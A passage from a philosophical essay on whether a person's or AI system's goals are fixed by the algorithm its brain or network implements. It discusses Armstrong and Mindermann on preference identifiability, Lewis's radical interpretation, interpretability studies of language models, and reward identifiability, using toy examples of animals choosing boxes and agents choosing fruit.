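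But the four accounts in the table all describe *a*, *b* and their product, and differ by a label, a rescaling or a couple of minus signs, so they are about equally long. Ku also concedes that nobody can compute Kolmogorov complexity exactly and suggests using an approximation. When two accounts are nearly the same length, the choice of approximation could determine which one is selected.

Charity excludes the negated account, because an animal that always picks the worst box is not instrumentally rational. Charity therefore breaks the tie, but it is a normative assumption, because nothing in the brain's workings counts against the negated account. In a discussion of consciousness, Ku defends charity by arguing that if we can interpret someone either as nearly always speaking falsely or as often speaking truly, we need a compelling reason to choose the first. That seems correct for people,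 who have to get many things right to survive.

Charity less clearly excludes the swapped account. On that account, the animal's desire for nuts jumps from 0.6 to 0.9 after the rustle, while its beliefs about where the food is stay the same. This seems bizarre, but it needn't be incoherent, because an animal could consistently believe that noises are no guide to food and want nuts more when it hears a rustle. To exclude this account, we need a further rule, such as Dennett's rule that an agent believes what it ought to believe given its evidence.

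Charity favours the all-desire account, on which the animal never makes a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann note that someone who wants to do exactly what they do has no regret. If we were as charitable as possible, we would interpret everyone this way, so Ku needs the other criteria to outweigh charity. Ambition might do this, if it favours accounts that attribute beliefs as well as desires. Compression might also do it in a brain that uses the same number for several purposes. If the animal also used *b* to decide whether to fight for berries, stating its taste for berries once could be shorter than building it into each desire.

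Armstrong and Mindermann remark that a formal definition of a reasonable account would probably be enough to solve their problem. Ku's criteria are a candidate for that definition, and a larger brain would have more structure to apply them to than this animal's does. The animal mainly shows that the general criteria may need to be supplemented with more specific ones.

### When several algorithms score equally

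Ku refers to "the" algorithm that best satisfies the criteria, and the summary includes no rule for breaking ties. The procedure it describes averages over a person's possible continuations and then across people, but not over rival interpretations of the same brain.

Exact ties might be rare in something as complicated as a human brain, but near-ties are a bigger worry because the summary doesn't specify how much compression to give up for more charity. Take a man who buys lottery tickets every week. According to account X, he wants money and often misjudges the odds. According to account Y, he wants money and also enjoys the suspense, so the tickets are a sensible purchase. Suppose X takes 900 bits and makes 70% of his choices rational, while Y takes 1,000 bits and makes 95% of them rational. Y wins only if each extra percentage point of rationality counts for more than four bits. An AI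 acting on X might talk him out of buying the tickets, while an AI acting on Y might buy them for him.

One could pick a winner at random, but then two machines built to the same specification might pursue different goals. Averaging the rival utility functions would avoid that, and would work well if they mostly agreed. But averaging the ordinary and negated accounts gives every food a utility of zero, so the AI would treat the animal as indifferent. Averaging the ordinary and swapped accounts (after scaling each so that its utilities add up to 1) gives nuts 0.47 and berries 0.53, a slight preference that neither account attributes to the animal.

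A more cautious rule is to act only on preferences that all the leading algorithms share, though this could leave the AI with few preferences to act on. Ku describes the program as a scaffold in which people could replace one component with a different philosophical theory, so any of these rules could be added. But the brain's causal structure doesn't determine which rule to add.

### Whether a perfect model of the brain is enough

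There is a simple argument that a complete model of a brain must settle what the person wants. You know your preferences, and whatever you know must be encoded somewhere in your brain, so a perfect simulation of your brain would contain that information too. Once we have specified the whole algorithm, there seems to be nothing to add about your preferences.

Steven Byrnes once asked Armstrong whether a complete, perfect model of the human brain would help an AI learn what people want. Byrnes guessed that the answer would be no, unless we also had a function that took in a snapshot of the model and returned the person's beliefs, preferences and biases. Armstrong sets out much the same position in *Learning human preferences* (2020), which distinguishes three things we might know about an agent:

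- Black-box knowledge is knowing its policy.
- White-box knowledge is knowing its internal workings as well. A reader compares this to having a program's source code with all the names replaced by random strings.
- Structured white-box knowledge is having the code with labels that tell us which parts are the beliefs, the preferences and the "action selector", the part that chooses what to do.

Several labellings can fit the same white box. Without restrictions, we could give any part any label. Suppose we require that observations update the beliefs and preferences, and that both feed into the action selector. This rules out the most arbitrary labellings, but we can still swap the labels "beliefs" and "preferences", as in the swapped account of the animal. We can also apply those two labels to parts that only pass information along, and count the rest of the agent as the action selector.

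Armstrong argues that a preference for simplicity works well for choosing between white boxes that produce the same behaviour, but makes this problem worse when we choose labels. The version with the enormous action selector is simpler than a reasonable one, because we don't have to specify where one part ends and the next begins.

A reader of the post disagrees, arguing that boundaries between parts add little length to a description, and that dividing a system into parts usually makes the description much shorter. For example, hockey teams switch ends after the first period. If we have described what each team is trying to do separately from how it plays, we only have to change the description of what it is trying to do. The reader adds that people find it useful to attribute preferences to one another, which is evidence that an AI would too.

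Armstrong replies that certain divisions are easy for people because they already have a theory of mind, an ability to interpret others' behaviour in terms of mental states. The same divisions might not be simple for a machine without that ability. Armstrong regards this as an open empirical question, which seems fair. The hockey example shows that separating aims from skills can shorten a description, but the shortest description of a brain might divide it in a way that doesn't correspond to beliefs and preferences.

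Armstrong proposes adding "structural assumptions". One is that preferences change much more slowly than beliefs, which would exclude the swapped account of the animal. Others are specific to people, for example that sudden changes in preferences accompany personal crises, or that shouting with a red face is a sign of anger. In the optimistic case, a few of these assumptions would let an algorithm work out the rest of human psychology. In the pessimistic case, preferences, beliefs and biases are so entangled that even a long list of examples would not separate them.

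Economists face a similar gap when they use brain data to judge what is good for people. In *When Should Neural Data Inform Welfare?*, Zhu (2025) treats neural signals, models of decision-making and normative standards of welfare as separate levels that must be linked.

Needing labels to identify preferences doesn't by itself make them indeterminate. A complete physical map of a human body wouldn't have the word "stomach" on it. To find the stomach, we would have to know that it is the organ that receives and digests food, and more detail in the map wouldn't replace that definition. The stomach would still have a definite location. Armstrong has shown that we can't infer preferences from an unlabelled model without some account of what preferences are, but there could still be a definite answer about what a person prefers.

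The argument from self-knowledge has the opposite weakness, since it supports the claim that the information is in the brain but gives no way to find it. To use Ana's own sense of what she wants, we would need another label to identify which of her brain processes is that sense. We would also have to trust that sense, which Armstrong and Mindermann warn against because people's assessments of their own rationality are so changeable.

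The comparison with the stomach fails if reasonable definitions of "preference" pick out different things, since any sensible definition of a stomach picks out the same organ. We might define Ana's preference by what her hand does, what she tells her friend to do, or what she would endorse after reflection. Her brain could fix all three exactly without determining which of them is what she really wants. Ku chooses reflection, and many people would agree, but that choice is as much a judgment about what an AI ought to satisfy as about how brains work.

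Another reader asks what follows if an agent's preferences are a function of many of its parts, calculated only by an onlooker, so that no single part corresponds to them. The preferences would still be real, just as the average age of a family is a fact about the family even if no member is that age. Ku's method can allow for this, since its translation takes whole brain states as input. But we would still have to justify choosing one function over another, and Armstrong agrees that preferences are a way of interpreting an agent, though perhaps a natural one once we have defined them well.

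Armstrong and Ku therefore disagree less than they seem to. Coherence and instrumental rationality are structural assumptions in Armstrong's sense, and Ku states them openly. They differ mainly over how much we have to assume: Ku relies on a few general principles that would apply to any mind, whereas Armstrong expects to need many judgements about humans in particular. Armstrong's alternative labellings show that a diagram plus simplicity is not enough, but Ku's criteria are stricter, and Armstrong's post doesn't construct a rival that satisfies them all. Ku has shown that one can write a definition of someone's values without labelling the parts of their brain by hand, but hasn't shown that it gives a unique or sensible answer for any real person. When Ku wrote about the program, about 42% of its procedures had automated tests. These were generally the easier ones, because the program is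 written for an infinitely powerful computer and is hard to test on an ordinary one.

Ku also proposes checking the whole approach by applying the theory of meaning to people's own concept of "ought" and seeing whether what they mean by it matches the ethical theory in the program. A mismatch would be a useful warning, but a match would be weaker evidence because the check also relies on interpreting people charitably. Someone who doubted that principle would have the same reason to doubt the result.

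## The view that meaning and generalisation select one algorithm

Ku chooses between algorithms by looking at what happens inside a brain. But brain states are usually about things outside the brain, and people eventually face situations that nobody has tested. Two algorithms that match the brain's causal structure equally well could still differ in how well they fit what its states are about and what the person does in new situations. If one fits better, premise (2) is false, and the goals in that algorithm are the person's goals.

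### What the states stand for

The three-range device described earlier computes OR if its middle voltage range counts as 1 and AND if that range counts as 0. In *The Nature of Physical Computation*, Shagrir (2022) adds a second device that receives the same two inputs. Its output is high when exactly one input is high, low when both are low, and in the middle range otherwise.

| | First device | Second device | The pair on inputs 1 and 1 |
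|---|---|---|---|
| Middle counts as 0 | AND | XOR | 1 and 0, which is binary for two |
| Middle counts as 1 | OR | OR | 1 and 1 |

On the first reading the pair adds two binary digits. On the second it works out the same OR twice. Shagrir accepts that the pair implements both, as a plain physical fact, but distinguishes implementing an automaton from computing with it. The argument has four steps:

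- One physical system can implement several automata at once.
- When scientists classify a system by what it computes, they may count one of these automata in one setting and a different one elsewhere.
- So something besides implementation must select the automaton that counts.
- That something is, at least in part, what the system's states represent.

Suppose a sensor's low and middle outputs both stand for apples and its high output stands for oranges, so the low and middle outputs are grouped together. If we move the sensor to a place where the middle output stands for oranges, it computes a different function, although its wiring is the same. If the outputs stood for green and red instead of apples and oranges, the sensor would still compute the same function, because only the grouping matters here.

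Even after we use content to select one algorithm, the algorithm alone does not determine the machine's goal. A machine that collects apples and a machine that collects oranges could compute exactly the same thing, so we still need the content to know which goal a machine has.

Coelho Mollo and Dewhurst reply that nothing needs selecting, because the real computation is the one with three values. Shagrir answers with the example of a batch of sensors that all do their job by computing the same function. If someone discovered that a few of them also respond to an extra voltage range, Coelho Mollo and Dewhurst would have to conclude that those few compute something different. Careful measurement can nearly always find such a difference, so hardly any two machines would compute the same thing. This is a good argument about how scientists classify machines, but it is weaker when applied to a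 single machine, since the three-valued description could still be the most complete.

Another objection is that these examples stipulate what the states represent. Shagrir replies that both sides agree that computing systems often carry content, and disagree only about whether it affects what they compute. But he concedes in a note to an earlier article, *In defense of the semantic view of computation* (Shagrir 2018), that some systems have internal states with no content, and that what they compute is then "truly" indeterminate. The argument therefore supports determinate goals only if something else gives the states their content.

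### Working out what Karl wants

Radical interpretation is the task of working out from scratch what someone believes, desires and means. Donald Davidson, who named it in 1973, let the interpreter use only behaviour as evidence. Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, describes Davidson's method using an imaginary man called Karl. We start with the sentences Karl accepts, and work out their meanings and his beliefs at the same time. If Karl shouts "Ionlay!" at a large dog, he may have mistaken it for a lion, or his word may apply to dogs as well as lions. Davidson prefers interpretations that make Karl's beliefs mostly true and his language reasonably simple.

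Lewis lets the interpreter use every physical fact about Karl, including the state of every particle in him, his history, and what he would have done in other circumstances. Lewis asks how these facts determine what Karl wants, not how anyone could find it out. He assumes that if these facts don't determine Karl's desires, nothing does, so two physically identical Karls could not have different desires.

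Lewis proposes six constraints. Charity requires us to interpret Karl as believing and wanting roughly what we would if we had his evidence and upbringing. Rationalisation requires that his beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does, ideally so that his actual choice has the highest expected utility. The other four connect these attitudes to his language. Together, the six constraints exclude the more bizarre accounts of a person, such as Armstrong and Mindermann's description of a man who hates food but reliably gets it, since hating food gives him no reason to get it.

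These constraints don't settle cases of ordinary mistakes, and Lewis accepts this. Often no interpretation satisfies every constraint perfectly, and different ways of balancing them give different results. Lewis's example is a compulsive thief with confused desires. A smoker who keeps failing to quit seems similar.

Lewis won't accept a perfect tie, however. If someone proved that two conflicting interpretations of Karl both satisfied every constraint perfectly, Lewis would conclude that we had missed a constraint. He calls this a "credo", and it is hard to see it as more than that, though he adds that nobody has given a convincing example of such a tie. The philosopher Kirk Ludwig offers a reason to share Lewis's attitude. We don't only use the concepts of belief and desire to make sense of other people's behaviour; we also apply them directly to ourselves. If those concepts are more than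 tools for explaining behaviour, there is a real question about which of two equally successful theories of Karl is correct. This argument has some force for people, but it gives us no way to answer the question.

Facts about other people might break some ties. Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, considers a pocket calculator in which a certain hardware state means that register 17 holds a certain number. The state means this because of what it usually does in calculators of that model. Even if the state has unusual effects in one faulty calculator, register 17 still holds that number. Similarly, a state of Ana's brain might count as a desire for cigarettes because of what it does in most people, even if it plays an odd role in her.

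But it may be unclear which group to compare someone with. Comparing Ana with all humans could give a different answer from comparing her with other smokers. Lewis says that if the best interpretations still conflict, Karl's attitudes are indeterminate to that extent. We could then attribute to him only what those interpretations agree on.

### From an algorithm to a list of thoughts

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a version of Lewis's problem for computers. The problem is to work out a system's beliefs, goals and other attitudes from the algorithm it is running, the states it is in and the relevant facts about its surroundings. A practical aim is "thought logging", which means keeping a running list of what a system believes and wants. A chess program's log might record the goal of winning, then a judgement that moving the queen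 will probably win, then the goal of moving the queen.

Lewis starts from the physical facts, so his account doesn't depend on how many algorithms fit them. Non-uniqueness is more of a problem for Chalmers's proposal, because "the algorithm it is running" may not refer to a single thing. For the chess program that protects its bishops, one algorithm might produce a log that lists keeping them as the goal, while another might produce a log that lists winning.

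Chalmers could avoid choosing between higher-level algorithms by deriving attitudes directly from the computational facts. For a neural network, these include its connections, weights, activity and history, and there is only one set of them. But Chalmers admits that nobody has a complete theory of what gives internal states their content, and one that works from billions of weights could be much harder to find than one that works from a few named variables. Without a theory that derives attitudes directly, the project needs either a rule for choosing an algorithm or evidence that every admissible algorithm gives the same log.

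According to Chalmers, most existing theories of content rely on two principles: a state represents whatever it correlates with under the right conditions (the information principle), and what it represents depends on what it makes the system do (the use principle). Researchers who trained a network on the board game Othello relied on both. They found patterns of activity that tracked whether a given square held a black or white piece. When they changed the pattern for one square from black to white, the network's moves suited the altered board.

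Methods like this need an independent record of the truth, such as the actual position of the pieces, to check the network's states against. They work for beliefs, but Chalmers notes that it is not obvious how to extend them to goals, because there is no such record of what a system wants.

Still, the two principles can favour some accounts over others that fit the causal structure equally well. The animal in the previous section stores numbers *a* and *b* for each box and goes to the box with the larger product. A rustle in the left box raises *a* for that box, so *a* carries information about where the food is. That counts against the swapped account, on which *a* is a desire. Under the use principle, roughly, an agent desires something if it acts in ways that would bring that thing about if the agent's beliefs were true. This counts against the negated account, on which the animal always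 picks the box it likes least.

The principles help less with the two-room heating controller. The voltage on its third wire carries the same information, and the boiler uses it in the same way, whether we take it to represent the average shortfall or the total. Facts about the surroundings don't help either, since each quantity determines the other in every pair of rooms.

### Whether content depends on the algorithm

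The principles worked on the animal because we had already described its brain in terms of *a* and *b*. A coarser algorithm has only one variable for each box, the product, and sends the animal to the box with the higher product. It fits the same brain perfectly, but it has no separate state that we could call a belief about food. So we have to decide which states to interpret before we can ask what they mean, and we need an algorithm to identify those states. This looks circular if content is supposed to select the algorithm.

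Geiger and colleagues accept the dependence openly. They illustrate it with the matching task that Sutter and colleagues gave to their networks. In this version, a child sees two shapes and two faces and should answer "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. The obvious algorithm checks the shapes, checks the faces and compares the results. For an internal state to represent that the faces match, it has to meet three conditions:

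- **Information:** the state carries information about whether the faces match.
- **Use:** the child uses that information to do the task.
- **Misrepresentation:** the state can be wrong, for instance by registering a match when one face is smiling and the other is frowning.

The last condition brings back the problem of deciding what counts as a mistake. Suppose a network follows the obvious algorithm, except that one mismatched pair of faces puts it in its "match" state and it gives the wrong answer. We can call this an error, but another algorithm fits the network better because it has a variable that means "the faces match, or they are that particular pair". On that algorithm, the state was correct. As Geiger and colleagues recognise, we can call the state mistaken only if we prefer the simpler algorithm even though it fits less accurately. The same choice arises with the man who buys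 lottery tickets, who may misjudge the odds or enjoy the suspense.

One reply to the circle is that we don't have to interpret everything at once. Geiger and colleagues take the content of the inputs and outputs as given and ask only about the states in between. Shagrir similarly thinks that what the inputs and outputs represent is often but not always enough to settle the computation. This gives us a starting point, but people usually disagree about goals because they disagree about what happens between the inputs and outputs.

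A better reply is that two things can depend on each other and both be definite. If x + y = 10 and x − y = 2, neither equation alone determines x or y, but together they give x = 6 and y = 4. Lewis suggests a similar approach to Karl. If we can't settle any of his attitudes separately, we can consider every complete interpretation and keep those that best satisfy all the constraints. This works only if there are enough independent constraints. If the second equation were 2x + 2y = 20, it would add nothing to the first, and infinitely many pairs of numbers would remain.

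### Predicting new cases

How a system generalises is a promising source of further constraints. Geiger and colleagues reach this idea even though they start by accepting a very permissive notion of implementation. They describe a second circuit for the shapes-and-faces task, which checks whether the shapes match and then works out the final answer directly from all four pictures, without ever storing whether the faces match. But we can recover whether the faces match, because they do exactly when the shape result and the final answer are both "yes" or both "no". With a suitable alignment map, this circuit therefore implements the obvious algorithm too.

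Many people would say that the circuit doesn't really use that algorithm. Intervening on it is awkward, because to make it behave as if the shapes differed, we have to change the rule that computes the final answer as well as a stored value. Geiger and colleagues still count it as an implementation, since the map shows exactly how to control the circuit in the way the algorithm predicts. They are even willing to allow unlimited maps, despite Sutter and colleagues' theorem.

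They then deny that every implementation explains what a system does, because we usually want to explain what the system will do with new inputs and after further learning, not only the behaviour we have already seen. Most tasks have no exact boundary anyway.

Suppose the child next sees two shapes and two arrows. If she uses the obvious algorithm and can tell up from down, she only has to check whether the arrows match, as she did with the faces, and the rest of the algorithm stays the same. The second circuit has no separate matching check to reuse, so its success with faces is little reason to expect success with arrows. If the child fails, Geiger and colleagues would conclude that her internal state represented sameness only within a limited range, if at all.

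As evidence that this works in real models, they cite Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. The study used a Llama language model with 8 billion parameters and tried to predict whether its answers would be correct. In one task, the model has to say whether a price lies between a lower and an upper limit. One algorithm for this compares the price with each limit. The researchers first searched the model for states that seemed to store the results of these two comparisons.

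To predict whether the model would answer a new question correctly, the researchers copied the relevant state from that question into questions the model had already answered correctly. If those answers changed as the algorithm implied, the model had probably carried out that step properly, so they predicted a correct answer to the new question. They scored each method by how often it would rank a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5.

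When the researchers changed the currency format, this method scored 0.86 and the model's confidence in its answers scored 0.63. When they changed the language in a task about names, the scores were almost 1.00 and 0.77. The method scored highest on eight of ten such changes. It was less useful where the researchers knew little about the algorithm. On familiar questions from an exam covering many subjects, the model's confidence predicted its success slightly better.

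Huang and colleagues found that some states in the model's early layers fit the algorithm well, as measured by IIA, but predicted poorly whether the model would answer unfamiliar questions correctly. They suggest that if two candidate locations for a variable have similar IIA, we might break the tie by preferring the one that predicts better.

That rule could break ties between algorithms without any theory of content. But the team took each algorithm from earlier work and compared possible locations for its variables, not rival algorithms. Predicting whether a model will get a price right is also quite different from finding out what its goals are.

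The animal shows how the same idea could apply to wants. Suppose it eats berries until it is sick of them, so that *b* for the right-hand box falls from 2 to 0.5. With *a* at 0.6 on the left and 0.4 on the right, the products are now 0.6 and 0.2, and it goes left. If a rustle on the right changes *a* to 0.1 and 0.9, the products are 0.1 and 0.45, and it goes right. The detailed algorithm predicts both choices from a single change in taste, while the coarse algorithm can't predict either until we have measured the new scores. That is a reason to prefer the algorithm that separates beliefs from desires, and it doesn't depend on having labelled them first.

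### Whose explanation counts

Different people want to predict different things about the animal. A keeper who feeds it the same food every week may need only the coarse algorithm, which is shorter and just as accurate for that purpose. Someone planning to change its diet needs the detailed one. According to the coarse algorithm, the animal wants to visit the higher-scoring box, while according to the detailed one, it wants berries more than nuts. If the best explanation decides which algorithm counts, what the animal wants seems to depend on who wants the explanation. Geiger and colleagues say that good explanations depend on the interests, limitations and background knowledge of their audience, and they expect the right restrictions on alignment maps to vary between kinds of system and kinds of task.

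The natural reply is that our interests determine only which situations we want to predict, and the facts then determine which algorithm predicts them better. The detailed algorithm also doesn't contradict the keeper's, since it includes everything in the keeper's and covers more cases. So perhaps an animal's goals are those in the algorithm that covers the most cases.

Taken literally, though, that rule would select the complete wiring of the brain, or every weight in a network, because no other description predicts the system better. No part of that description is labelled as a goal. To get an algorithm that includes goals, we have to trade some accuracy for brevity, and people can disagree about how much. Dennett's Brown and Jones could therefore remain tied, each dismissing different choices of Ella's as noise.

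Geiger and colleagues also partly answer this. They cite evidence that people and neural networks both tend to generalise in ways that have short descriptions, and that during training some networks gradually replace memorised answers with a general method. If a system learns by finding short rules, then in preferring short explanations we are partly preferring ones that match how it works. This makes the choice of algorithm much less arbitrary, though it doesn't determine exactly how much accuracy to give up for brevity.

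New inputs also can't distinguish between algorithms that give the same output for every input. If we add a third room to the heating system, for example, both accounts predict heating when A + B + C < 60, and they still agree however many rooms we add. Testing a system on unfamiliar inputs only shows more of its policy, and Armstrong and Mindermann's result holds even when we know the whole policy.

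Further training can provide evidence that a network's current behaviour doesn't. A network with fixed weights has a complete policy, but that policy doesn't specify how the network would change if someone resumed its training. Two algorithms could therefore both fit everything the network does now but have different implications for what it would learn next. Huang and colleagues didn't test this, since they changed the questions but not the weights. This extra evidence is harder to get for people. They never stop learning, so a complete account of what a person would do in every situation already includes what they would do after any experience.

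## Whether the rival algorithms disagree about goals

Suppose that several algorithms still fit a system after every test, including those of meaning and generalisation. The system's goals are indeterminate only if those algorithms imply different goals, which is premise (4). If they all imply that the system wants apples, then it wants apples, whichever of them we use to describe it.

This suggests an agreement test, on which a value attribution is determinately true if it holds on every admissible algorithm, determinately false if it fails on every one, and indeterminate otherwise. Lewis proposes a version of this test when he advises attributing to Karl only what the best interpretations agree on.

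Supervaluationism, a theory of vague words, uses the same idea. In *Vagueness, Truth and Logic*, Fine (1975) holds that a vague sentence is true if and only if it is true on every acceptable way of making its words completely precise. His example is a blob on the border between pink and red. "The blob is pink" is neither true nor false, because we could draw the line between the colors on either side of the blob. But wherever we draw it, "the blob is pink and red" is false and "the blob is pink or red" is true. Fine has since proposed a different theory of vagueness, but the agreement test could be right about goals even if supervaluationism is false.

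The test has the odd consequence that an agent can determinately have a favourite fruit when it is indeterminate which fruit that is. This happens if some admissible algorithms rank apples first and the others rank pears first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* reports a similar complaint about supervaluationists, who accept that there is a last day on which someone is a child but then deny that they mean there is a sharp threshold. For goals the problem is practical, because a machine built to supply the agent's favourite fruit would have no way to determine which fruit to bring.

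The test also needs to exclude trivial algorithms. Every system fits an algorithm that goes from situation to action in a single step, like the one that scored perfectly on GPT-2's sums. This algorithm includes no goals, so if it were admissible, no value attribution would hold on every admissible algorithm. Fine's theory suggests a solution, because it makes the truth of a vague sentence depend on the completely precise versions of its words and not on partly precise ones. Similarly, we can set aside an algorithm that leaves out the intermediate steps and consider the more detailed ones that fill them in. We still have to decide how detailed the algorithms should be, since a full wiring diagram includes no goals either.

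### Apples and pears

Imagine an agent that can take action *a*, which yields an apple, or action *b*, which yields a pear. It always takes *a*. Here are four algorithms it might be running:

| | What it stores | What it picks | Usual choice | Choice after the fruits swap | 40% chance of an apple, or a sure pear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm 1 | Apple 2, pear 1, nothing 0 | Highest score | *a* | *b* | Pear |
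| Algorithm 2 | Apple −2, pear −1, nothing 0 | Lowest score | *a* | *b* | Pear |
| Algorithm 3 | Action *a* 2, action *b* 1 | Strongest action | *a* | *a* | No prediction |
| Algorithm 4 | Apple 4, pear 1, nothing 0 | Highest score | *a* | *b* | Gamble |

If we have only seen the agent's usual choice, all four are possible. Algorithm 3 has no variable for fruit, so under that algorithm the agent doesn't want apples. It just has a stronger tendency to take *a*.

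Now we tell the agent that the fruits have swapped, so that *a* yields a pear and *b* yields an apple. Algorithms 1, 2 and 4 switch to *b*, while Algorithm 3 stays with *a*. Either choice rules out at least one algorithm, so the tie was only underdetermination. (Psychologists use related tests to detect habits in people and animals.) The encyclopedia's entry on vagueness compares such ties to murder inquiries in which the suspect had an identical twin. Detectives could not settle some of these until they learned that identical twins have different fingerprints.

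In the swap test, an agent running Algorithm 1 might stay with *a* because it didn't believe us, and an agent running Algorithm 3 might eventually switch to *b* if its experiences can change the strengths of its actions. The agent's first choice after the news is therefore the most informative, and we need some independent evidence that the agent understood the news and believed it.

The agent prefers apples to pears under both Algorithm 1 and Algorithm 4, but the strength of the preference differs. If both algorithms multiply a fruit's score by the chance of getting it, we can distinguish them by offering the agent a choice between a certain pear, which scores 1, and a 40% chance of an apple. Under Algorithm 1 the gamble scores 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, so the agent takes the pear. Under Algorithm 4 it scores 0.4 × 4 = 1.6, so the agent takes the gamble. Any chance of an apple between 25% and 50% would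 also distinguish them. The same reasoning fixed Carla's utility for the film.

A defender of Algorithm 4 could say that the agent scores apples at 4 but is pessimistic, and treats any chance of getting an apple as half as large as it is. A 40% chance is then worth 0.2 × 4 = 0.8, just as on Algorithm 1, and the two accounts predict the same choices between fruits. But we could tell the agent that an apple has a 60% chance of falling from a tree today, and offer it a choice between a pear if the apple falls and a 40% chance of a pear. An agent running Algorithm 1 bets on the apple falling, since 0.6 is more than 0.4. The pessimist takes the 40% chance, because it acts as if the apple had a 30% chance of falling.

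If the pessimism appears only when an apple is the prize, though, no bet of this kind will reveal it. We could look for a separate "pessimism" state inside the agent, but if there isn't one, halving the chance and halving the score are two ways of describing the same number.

### Turning the scores upside down

Algorithms 1 and 2 agree in every column of the table, and they would still agree if more columns were added. Let *v* be any score in Algorithm 1 and *w* = −*v* the matching score in Algorithm 2. The option with the highest *v* always has the lowest *w*, and multiplying both scores by the same probability doesn't change this.

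Interventions can't distinguish the two algorithms. If we reduce the apple's score to 0.5, Algorithm 1 compares it with the pear's score of 1 and picks the pear. In Algorithm 2's terms, we have changed the apple's score to −0.5, and Algorithm 2 also picks the pear because its score of −1 is lower. More generally, setting *v* to any number *x* has the same effect as setting *w* to −*x*. Further training can't distinguish them either if we translate the learning rule in the same way, so that a good meal raises *v* by 0.1 and lowers *w* by 0.1.

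Limiting the alignment map to linear functions helped Sutter and colleagues reject bad matches, but it doesn't exclude Algorithm 2, because negation is linear and reversible. With two scores, negation is even a rotation, since turning the point (2, 1) halfway around the origin gives (−2, −1). Geiger and colleagues describe two causal models related by a reversible translation as "two equivalent (and inter-translatable) descriptions" of one causal setup.

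Whether Algorithms 1 and 2 attribute different goals to the agent depends on how we interpret their scores. If a lower score means a stronger preference, as a lower score is better in golf, Algorithm 2 attributes the same preference for apples as Algorithm 1. If −2 instead means that the agent wants the apple less than the pear, Algorithm 2 describes an agent that reliably takes what it wants least. This second reading is the negated planner–reward pair, which disagrees with Algorithm 1 about goals.

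But the minus signs don't commit us to the second reading, because a causal model has no label showing that a higher number means "wanted more". We need something else to determine the sign.

A plausible candidate is the role of being sought. We could count a change in the apple's score as an increase in wanting if it makes the agent choose apples over more alternatives and give up more to get them. With that change, the score goes up in Algorithm 1 and down in Algorithm 2, but the agent seeks the apple in both. This applies Chalmers's use principle to the sign of a score.

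The physical sign of a quantity doesn't seem to matter to a machine's goals. One machine might store the apple's score as +2 volts and pick the option with the highest voltage, while another stores it as −2 volts and picks the lowest. The machines differ physically, but it would be strange to say that the second one dislikes apples.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that we can tell a real borderline case from a difference in notation by asking whether learning of the alternative should make us less confident. Someone who spells the word "judgment" shouldn't lose confidence in that spelling on learning that "judgement" is also correct. But someone who calls Martha a woman should become less confident on learning that she is younger than she looks and is a borderline case. Similarly, if we think the agent prefers apples, we have good reason to doubt it if we discover that Algorithm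 3 also fits, but not if we discover that Algorithm 2 does.

The rule that an agent wants what it seeks settles the sign only when the agent's behaviour consistently points in one direction, so it can't settle whether Ana, whose hand and instructions conflict, wants to smoke. Armstrong and Mindermann could also fairly call the rule a normative assumption, because it ties wanting to seeking, but it assumes much less than a complete theory of human biases does.

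Other relabellings can change the goals. The animal that multiplied *a* and *b* preferred berries if *b* was its desire, and nuts if *a* was. It seeks the larger product on both accounts, so the fact that it seeks this product doesn't show which account is right. To settle that, we needed the further fact that *a* changed in response to evidence about where the food was. For anyone who denies that such facts help determine content, the animal is a real example of premise (4).

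Some relabellings leave an agent's preferences alone but change how it seems to store them. Geiger and colleagues allow translations that divide a system into different but causally equivalent variables. For instance, we can replace the scores 2 and 1 with their total, *s* = 3, and their difference, *d* = 1. We can always recover the apple's score as (*s* + *d*) ÷ 2 and the pear's as (*s* − *d*) ÷ 2, so this version makes the same choices as Algorithm 1, including between gambles. In both, the agent prefers apples to pears and would give up a sure pear for any chance of an apple above 50%. But only Algorithm 1 has a separate variable for how much the agent wants apples. By the agreement test, the preference is determinate, but whether the agent stores a separate desire for apples is not.

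### Counting algorithms as the same

If we count algorithms as rivals whenever their notation differs, premise (1) is easy to satisfy but premise (4) is hard to satisfy. A general rule for when two algorithms are really the same would help. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proposes that two interpretations are equivalent if any network that implements one also implements the other.

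Under this rule, Algorithms 1 and 2 are equivalent if we allow alignment maps to include a minus sign. Algorithms 1 and 3 are not, because a network with nothing but a fixed tendency to take *a* would implement only Algorithm 3. The rule still depends on which maps we allow.

They also offer a way to estimate whether two networks share an interpretation without first working out what it is:

- Make a variant of the first network by altering parts that don't affect its behaviour.
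- Measure how well a linear function can convert the internal activity of one network into that of another.
- Check whether the first network is closer to its own variant than to the second network. If this comparison comes out each way about equally often, the networks probably share an interpretation.

Repeating this in both directions gives a score from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the two networks' interpretations are indistinguishable by this measure. Sun and Toneva tested it on networks that determine whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms by hand and made 100 networks for each. Four of the algorithms sort the list, in ascending or descending order, and two count to detect duplicates. Pairs of networks with the same algorithm scored high. The average score was 0.43 within the sorting group and 0.01 between sorting and counting.

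The middling score suggests that algorithms can be the same to different degrees. Sorting up and sorting down produce the same list in opposite orders, so one might have expected some of these algorithms to count as the same. The measure would ignore a change of sign in our fruit-picking agent's scores, since a linear function can undo it.

Sun and Toneva also applied the measure to the task of completing sentences with the right name. It averaged 0.13 between GPT-2 and Pythia models, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families. This agrees with earlier research that found different circuits in the two families.

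Neither these networks nor the XOR networks that Méloux and colleagues searched are agents with goals, so the results bear on premise (1) but not premise (4). A direct test would be to train a small agent to collect fruit, list every algorithm that fits it, keep one from each set of equivalent algorithms, and compare what those imply about the agent's preferences. The test would also need to include swaps and gambles, to check that the remaining algorithms predict the same choices.

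### When ambiguity in a reward matters

Even when two accounts disagree about a goal, the disagreement may not matter for what we want to do. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, make this precise. A reward is partially identifiable if unlimited evidence of some kind narrows it down to a group of reward functions but not to one. Let *f* be the function from a reward to the evidence it produces, and *g* the function from a reward to whatever we want to calculate from it. The evidence is good enough if, for every two rewards R₁ and R₂,

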